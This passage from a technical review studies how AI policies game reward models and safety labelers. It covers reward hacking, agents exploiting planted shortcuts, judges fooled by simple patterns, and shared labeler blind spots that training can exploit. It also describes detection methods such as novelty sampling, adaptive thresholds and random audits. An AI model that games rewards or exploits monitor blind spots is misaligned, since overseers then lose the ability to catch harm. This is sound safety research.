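Lee and colleagues counted shared misses directly. Their judge, Jev, confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. They ran two open guard classifiers on the same responses, with gates that held back the same share of doubtful cases. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about 3 of these and WildGuard about 4. By the formula above, adjusted for their slightly different miss rates, each classifier's correlation with Jev is about 0.45.

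Adding Llama-Guard-3 would cut the number of confident misses from 30 to 15. Raising Jev's gate so that it forwarded 30% of responses had the same effect.

In the human audit, ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed had a final label of harmful. The small model gpt-4o-mini caught none of them. Two much stronger models, gpt-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught only one, the same response. With only ten cases, a judge that catches one could have a true detection rate of up to about 39%. The annotators' disagreements also suggest that these cases were borderline, which may be why the judges missed them.

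Qwen3Guard labelled two of the ten responses as unsafe and flagged eight as either unsafe or controversial. Lee and colleagues selected many of the audited responses because Qwen3Guard had flagged them, so the count of eight isn't comparable with the other figures. In the same group, Qwen3Guard also flagged 52 responses whose final label was harmless.

A stronger second judge was more useful on the cases Jev was unsure about. On those cases, gpt-5.6-sol caught eight of the nine harmful responses and flagged 26% of the harmless ones, giving a J of about 0.63, compared with 0.2 for gpt-4o-mini.

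*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives similar evidence from AI agents that could exploit shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. Two judges from different developers decided whether each run had exploited its shortcut, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labelled 31 runs, mostly difficult ones. With unclear cases excluded, each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs (76%). When the two judges agreed with each other, they matched the human label on 18 of 23 runs (78%). So on hard cases, agreement between the judges hardly made their verdict more reliable.

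### What training does to the overlap

These joint miss rates describe a fixed set of behaviour, but training changes the behaviour and favours whatever every labeler passes. In the three-job example, suppose the missed unsafe work comes in ten equally common varieties, and a second labeler always catches nine of them but never the tenth. That tenth variety starts out a tenth as common as the missed work as a whole. By the earlier growth calculation, it takes over only about eight rounds later than the missed work would with one labeler.

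A second labeler that randomly catches 90% of the jobs the first one misses would help far more. Those jobs would no longer be worth the risk of a penalty, and the true cost would return to the intended 0.05. The two alternatives for the second labeler have the same detection rate before training but lead to completely different policies. The outcome depends on whether any profitable behaviour remains that the first and second labelers both reliably pass.

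Early experiments showed that combining several reward models can help. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A "gold" model again stood in for human judgement, and in some runs 25% of the labels were wrong. One method gave each response the lowest of its five scores, which resembles treating an action as unsafe when any labeler flags it. Another subtracted a penalty when the five scores disagreed.

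Both methods prevented overoptimisation when the system picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. With PPO they reduced it, and a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Averaging the five scores was less effective against overoptimisation, because one model's large overestimate can raise the average.

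Ensembles did less well in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final training stage. On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by the larger ensembles of the first kind beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the second kind and 85% for a single reward model.

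Five kinds of reward hacking survived even when the reward models in the ensemble came from different pretraining runs. For example, about half of a chat assistant's answers became lists, compared with only about 8% in the preference data. When a summarization model was trained for quality, its summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these features, so their scores showed no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

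Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three scoring layers on one shared model did about as well as three full reward models, which may mean that the full models' judgements were not very independent of one another. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), other researchers got better protection from ensembles with separate sets of small added weights than from ones that differed only in the scoring layer.

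Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested a panel of language model judges in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges had no answer key, and the researchers made them strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

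The judges shared false alarms on the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, where they tended to reject correct answers. The 750 training questions included only twelve such capitals that the untrained model got right, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those twelve. On questions outside the training set, models trained on that vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known before training.

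A separate test confirmed that those few verdicts caused the refusals. Using a less strict grader, Yue and Vance changed only the twelve verdicts by hand, from all accepted to all rejected, and Llama's refusals rose from 5% to 90%. The models could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in models trained with single judges, the models correctly named over 90% of the capitals they had refused to give.

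This is strong evidence that a panel can pass a shared error on to a policy, but it doesn't show the same for shared misses. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model mostly memorised the answer to that one question. The form of an answer was an exception, since models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. Shared misses tied to a style or a recognisable kind of request might therefore spread. Yue and Vance tried one refusal task, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so the experiment couldn't settle whether safety labelers pass on such errors.

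### Labelers with different methods or inputs

A second labeler is more likely to catch what the first one misses if the two fail for different reasons. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers that write out their judgement were fooled by simple patterns in up to 78% of cases, while verifiers that only output a score stayed robust. A policy that exploits this weakness would still face the score-only verifier. Different inputs could also help. A camera and a distance sensor fail under different conditions, and a detector that reads a model's internal activations may catch a lie that looks plausible in the text. But if both labelers learned from annotators who overlooked one kind of hazard, both may pass it even with different inputs, because they share a definition of harm.

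Some combinations of methods have already worked inside training.

| Combination | When an answer or response passes | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based mathematics checker and small language model | either accepts it | 2.6 to 2.8 points higher accuracy |
| Majority vote of the policy's own answers and a formal proof checker | both support it | about as good as training with correct answers |
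| Jev and gpt-4o-mini | Jev confidently passes it, or gpt-4o-mini passes a doubtful case | more refusals, no clear gain in safety |

In the first of the two mathematics combinations that Gupta and Joshi describe, the small model accepts correct answers that the rule-based checker rejects, as in the TinyV experiment above. This removes false alarms but can add misses, whereas a safety labeler usually needs to reduce misses, even at the expense of more false alarms.

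The proof checker is a closer analogy for safety, because it can veto an answer that the majority supports. Three models trained with this veto did about as well on average as models trained with the correct answers, scoring 35.40 versus 35.56 in one comparison. Majority voting alone is risky, since training on it in another study reduced accuracy from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising. But a proof checker works only where people can state the requirement formally, which is rarely possible for judgements about harmful text or dangerous driving.

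Lee and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini only for doubtful cases, so it could not overrule Jev's confident misses. On Llama, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose from about 1.6% to between 2.3% and 2.6% of responses to harmful prompts, but the increase was not significant in either seed. On Qwen, the percentage fell in both seeds, but neither decrease was significant.

A second labeler can also be kept out of training and used to monitor the result. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this works better if the second labeler is developed separately. An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models missed some of the deterioration that a separately developed language model detected. In Lee and colleagues' WildGuard runs, the two outside judges also flagged few of the same responses. Of 310 late responses that WildGuard had passed and gpt-oss labelled harmful,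 Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe.

None of these experiments trained a policy against two safety labelers that read different inputs and could each reject what the other passed. A useful test would pair a guard classifier that reads the response with a detector that reads the policy's activations, and would reward the policy more for undetected harm than for safe behaviour. Trusted labels on samples from the start and end of training would show how much harm got past both labelers. If that amount stayed low while each labeler missed more harm on its own, the policy would have learned to evade each labeler separately but not both at once.

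## Can new labels keep pace with a changing policy?

Training can lead a policy to behaviour that was not in any labeler's training data, however many labelers check it. The labelers' error rates then change even though their weights stay the same. Developers can collect trusted labels on the new behaviour and use them to retrain the labeler, move its threshold or measure its errors. Trusted labels are expensive, so developers have to choose which behaviour to label.

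### How far error rates can move

Answer checkers, for example, can miss more errors when the model they judge is stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, failed to reject 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its J for the stronger model was therefore at most 0.17. The comparison used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so harder problems don't explain the gap. Weaker models tended to make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

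Gupta and Joshi cite these figures as evidence that a checker's errors shift as a policy improves. But Zhou and colleagues compared finished models and used no reinforcement learning, so their result shows what might happen if training turned a weak model into a strong one. The judge and the stronger solver are also both Qwen models, so shared mistakes may explain part of the drop, although nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

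Gupta and Joshi also report two cases of drift during training. In one, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria it newly marked as met, the share marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. In the other case, the reward was based on a majority vote among the policy's own answers. The accuracy of that reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Neither case measures the miss rate of a fixed labeler, and the faulty unit tests that Zhang studied showed no such growth in errors. Because drift may or may not occur, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

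### Labelling what is new

After each batch, Chirra and colleagues use novelty sampling to request labels when the policy has reached states that the evaluator hasn't seen.

1. Convert each state into a short code. If the state is a vector s of d numbers, the code is the sign of each entry of As, where A is a fixed n × d matrix of random numbers.
2. Look up how often that code occurs in the trajectories that the evaluator has already labelled. The state is new if the count is zero.
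3. Show the evaluator every trajectory with at least e new states.
4. Store the labels, update the counts and retrain the classifier on the stored labels.

This way of coding states is called SimHash. Two states separated by an angle of θ degrees agree on each sign with probability 1 − θ/180. With 16 signs, two states 10 degrees apart share the whole code about 40% of the time. A longer code separates states more finely and leads to more questions. The number of questions falls by itself as the policy settles.

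In a comparison with three runs per method, novelty sampling worked better than choosing trajectories by the classifier's uncertainty, which worked better than choosing them at random. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 labelled trajectories, and the other methods had 2,000.

The amount of labeling work depends on how many verdicts each trajectory needs, as well as on the number of trajectories. On Point Circle, the evaluator gave one verdict on each of about 890 trajectories. On Point Goal, it judged every step of 7,892 trajectories, each 1,000 steps long. That makes about 7.9 million verdicts, which a script can produce but people can't.

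Novelty sampling also has gaps. The code depends only on the state, because including the action made performance worse, so a dangerous new action in a familiar state doesn't trigger a request for a label. Doubling every number in the state vector s also leaves the code unchanged. And once the evaluator has labelled a trajectory containing a code, that code no longer counts as new, even if the retrained classifier still gets it wrong. A policy that enters a region with underestimated costs therefore doesn't always get the feedback that would correct the estimates.

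### Learning from few or inconsistent labels

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, turns verdicts on trajectories into step-by-step costs with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward. The network gives each step a factor between zero and one. The product of these factors is the estimated probability that the trajectory is still acceptable:

P(acceptable up to step T) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T

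The cost of step t is −log p_t. If p_t is 1, 0.98 and 0.5 over three steps, the product is 0.49 and the costs are 0, 0.02 and 0.69, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the total cost. The requirement that 90% of trajectories be acceptable becomes a budget of −log 0.9, or about 0.105, for the average total cost of a trajectory. This budget is slightly stricter than the requirement, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average.

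Chirra and colleagues found such a product too unstable to train on. Low and colleagues use its logarithm, keep each log factor from falling below −7, and collect verdicts at several points along each trajectory.

The network also outputs a spread for each step's cost. TraCeS requests labels for the trajectories whose total cost has the largest standard deviation relative to its mean.

With 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, TraCeS kept the average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. With a simpler estimator and the same number of labelled trajectories, the average cost exceeded the limit on ten. Using fewer labels reduced reward on some tasks. On Walker2d, TraCeS earned a reward of 1,657, compared with 2,211 when it used about 5,700 labelled trajectories. Results also varied between runs. On PointCircle2, the average cost was 22.1 with a standard deviation of 17.7, so some runs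 probably went over the limit.

The figure of 1,000 again understates the labelling. The annotator gave a verdict every 5 or 20 steps, which can mean 50 verdicts per trajectory, and the estimator had already trained on an existing labelled dataset. Without that earlier training, TraCeS still met the limit on all four tasks tested, but earned less reward. When the annotator gave only one verdict, at the end of each trajectory, the average cost was still 50.8 on HalfCheetah and 26.6 on AntRun, even with 5,000 labelled trajectories.

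Low and colleagues also compared their selection rule with random selection, again using 1,000 trajectories.

| Task | Cost, random selection | Cost, TraCeS selection |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 31.1 | 18.0 |
| BallRun | 30.8 | 24.3 |
| PointCircle1 | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| CarCircle2 | 14.8 | 22.6 |

Random selection exceeded the limit on Hopper and BallRun. On the other ten tasks, both methods met the limit, and random selection had the lower cost on five. Random labels are therefore often useful for training as well as for measurement.

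Real annotators are less consistent than a script. In a small test with three runs, a person judged whether a simulated robot fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled trajectories per run, TraCeS policies still fell in 33.3% of trajectories, but this was an encouraging improvement on the 50.0% for the method of Chirra and colleagues.

TraCeS also assumes that the annotators' standard stays reasonably stable. Low and colleagues tested a different cost limit, 50 instead of 25, but never changed the limit during a run. If annotators became stricter halfway through a run, the estimator would train on both the stored verdicts and new ones that contradict them.

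### Adjusting a threshold from errors in use

The conformal thresholds described earlier require new cases to resemble the calibration set. Adaptive conformal inference drops this requirement by adjusting the threshold after every observation. Let α be the share of errors that the developer accepts, and let err_t be one if an error occurs at step t and zero otherwise. The working level α_t starts at α and then follows

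α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − err_t),

where η is a step size. A lower α_t makes the threshold more cautious. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use α = 0.2 and η = 0.05 in a robot's safety filter. An error then lowers α_t by 0.04 and a step without an error raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in five has an error.

The level can't drift far. Once it reaches zero, the threshold is so cautious that no error can occur, and once it reaches one, every step counts as an error. Adding up the updates over T steps then shows that the share of errors differs from α by at most

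(max(α, 1 − α) + η) / (Tη).

With these settings the bound is 17/T, where T is the number of steps. The share of errors lies between 3% and 37% after 100 steps, and between 18.3% and 21.7% after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of cases, including those that a changing policy produces. But it limits only the long-run average, so all the errors could fall in the few moments when they are most dangerous.

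Cao and Bansal apply the rule to a world model's prediction of the robot's next camera image, in compressed form. When the real image arrives, the filter measures its distance from the prediction, and the formula counts an error if that distance exceeds the current radius. The filter then evaluates each proposed action by the least safe outcome within that radius of the prediction, so it intervenes earlier when recent predictions have been poor.

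They also cap the radius to keep the filter from becoming too cautious, which weakens the guarantee. In their simulated arm task, the cap allows up to a fraction 0.30 + 17/T of steps to exceed the radius, with 95% confidence. Even this weaker guarantee holds only if new trajectories resemble the calibration trajectories, and they note that the filter's own interventions can break this assumption.

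In one test, a simulated car drove onto a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe, the filter that measures disagreement between several networks, did not react because the networks all made the same wrong prediction. The car hit an obstacle. The adaptive filter detected the growing prediction error and steered the car away.

Cao and Bansal also replayed 480 runs on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing runs as theirs did. UNISafe did better in a simulated arm task with similar disturbances. It had the fewest failures there but often left the arm stuck.

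The choice of error signal matters as much as the update rule. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) present a filter that switches to a safe policy when the range of possible safety values for a proposed action suggests danger. They describe its guarantee as soft, but it had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold in a simulated car and in a Safety Gymnasium task. However, Cao and Bansal found that it reacted too late on the slippery patch. Its error signal compares two safety estimates from the same world model, which can agree while both are wrong.

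Cao and Bansal's bound covers errors in the predicted image, but a separate classifier decides which images show a failure. If that classifier misses a hazard, the robot can predict the image perfectly and still act unsafely.

To adapt a safety labeler's threshold in the same way, a developer would have to know when the labeler had missed something harmful. If the developer counted misses using the labeler's own verdicts, the count would always be zero, so α_t would rise by 0.01 at every step. After 80 steps it would reach one, and the threshold would let everything through. The method therefore needs trusted labels or some other independent evidence of harm.

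### Auditing a random sample

*Certified Safety Curation* uses a small set of trusted labels to audit training data. It starts with a fixed dataset of trajectories and a safety score learned from comparisons of short clips. It then draws 200 trajectories at random and obtains a trusted label for each, indicating whether its total cost exceeded the budget. The aim is to select high-scoring trajectories of which at most 25% are unsafe.

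Suppose a selection contains N trajectories, of which m are in the audit sample, and k of those m are unsafe. The test calculates the probability of finding k or fewer unsafe trajectories if slightly more than a quarter of the N were unsafe. The hypergeometric distribution gives this probability exactly, because the audit draws without replacement. The selection passes if the probability is at most 10%.

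The top-scoring 15% of the dataset would contain about 30 of the 200 audited trajectories. If four of the 30 were unsafe, the probability would be about 9.8% and the selection would pass. If five were unsafe, the probability would be about 20% and the selection would fail. The procedure tests the top 15% first, then tests larger selections until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed. If the top 15% fails, the procedure issues no certificate.

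The procedure issued certificates on four of 15 tasks. On the other 11, it made a cautious selection without a certificate. Policies trained to imitate the selected trajectories stayed within budget on 12 tasks. On Swimmer, the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20, even though only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe. The trained policy therefore needs its own audit, which can use the same kind of verdict on a random sample of its episodes.

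A changing policy also needs repeated audits, and the 10% limit applies to each audit separately. If a developer audited 20 versions of a dataset that were all too unsafe, up to two would pass on average. A 0.5% limit per audit would keep the chance of any wrong pass across all 20 below 10%, but would require more labels or cleaner data. Passes can also be misleading when they are rare. On the Ant task, fewer than 1% of simulated audits passed, and all of those were wrong.

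The test assumes that the audit labels are correct, as the simulator's labels were in these experiments. If auditors randomly missed 20% of unsafe trajectories, a selection that appeared 25% unsafe would really be about 31% unsafe. If they missed the same kinds of unsafe trajectories as the labeler, auditing a larger sample wouldn't reveal the errors.

### Finding a confident miss

The hardest case for all these methods is an unsafe action in a familiar situation that the labeler confidently marks safe.

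| Method | What triggers a label or adjustment | Does a confident miss in a familiar situation trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty sampling | a state with a new code | no |
| TraCeS selection | a large relative spread in predicted cost | no |
| Adaptive filter of Cao and Bansal | a large error in the predicted image | only if the prediction is also wrong |
| Random audit | chance | yes, as often as the miss occurs |

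Random checks sample behaviour regardless of whether the labeler flags it as new or uncertain. If misses make up 1% of behaviour, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. By the 3/n rule from earlier, misses that make up 0.1% of behaviour take about 3,000 checks for the same chance. If checkers recognise only half of the misses, they need about 600 checks at the 1% rate.

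Developers need fewer checks if they sample only behaviour that the labeler passed, since all of its misses are there. If the labeler flags 30% of behaviour, about 210 checks are enough instead of 300.

Spreading the checks over training works well when the missed behaviour is becoming more common. In the earlier growth example, where the ratio of missed to safe behaviour grows by a factor of 1.35 each round, 20 random checks per round give a 98% chance of seeing the missed behaviour at least once by the seventh round. By then it makes up about 6% of behaviour, and the developer has made 140 checks.

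Finding a miss doesn't correct the labeler, because one new label among thousands may not change it. In the arithmetic experiments, an occasional perfect checker only delayed the worst collapse. Targeted labels can do more. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy's majority vote supplied the reward, and trusted labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted them, but not when they chose the problems at random. A developer could use random checks to discover a kind of miss and then label many similar cases.

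Gupta and Joshi also report a test of retraining on known misses. Researchers searched for short strings that a language model judge wrongly accepted as answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Wrong acceptances during GRPO training fell from an average of 655 to 42 across ten runs, and none of the eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges on two datasets happened again with the retrained ones. A new search found other strings that the retrained judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The new labels removed the misses that the policy was exploiting, but a policy that trained for longer or explored more widely might have found the others.
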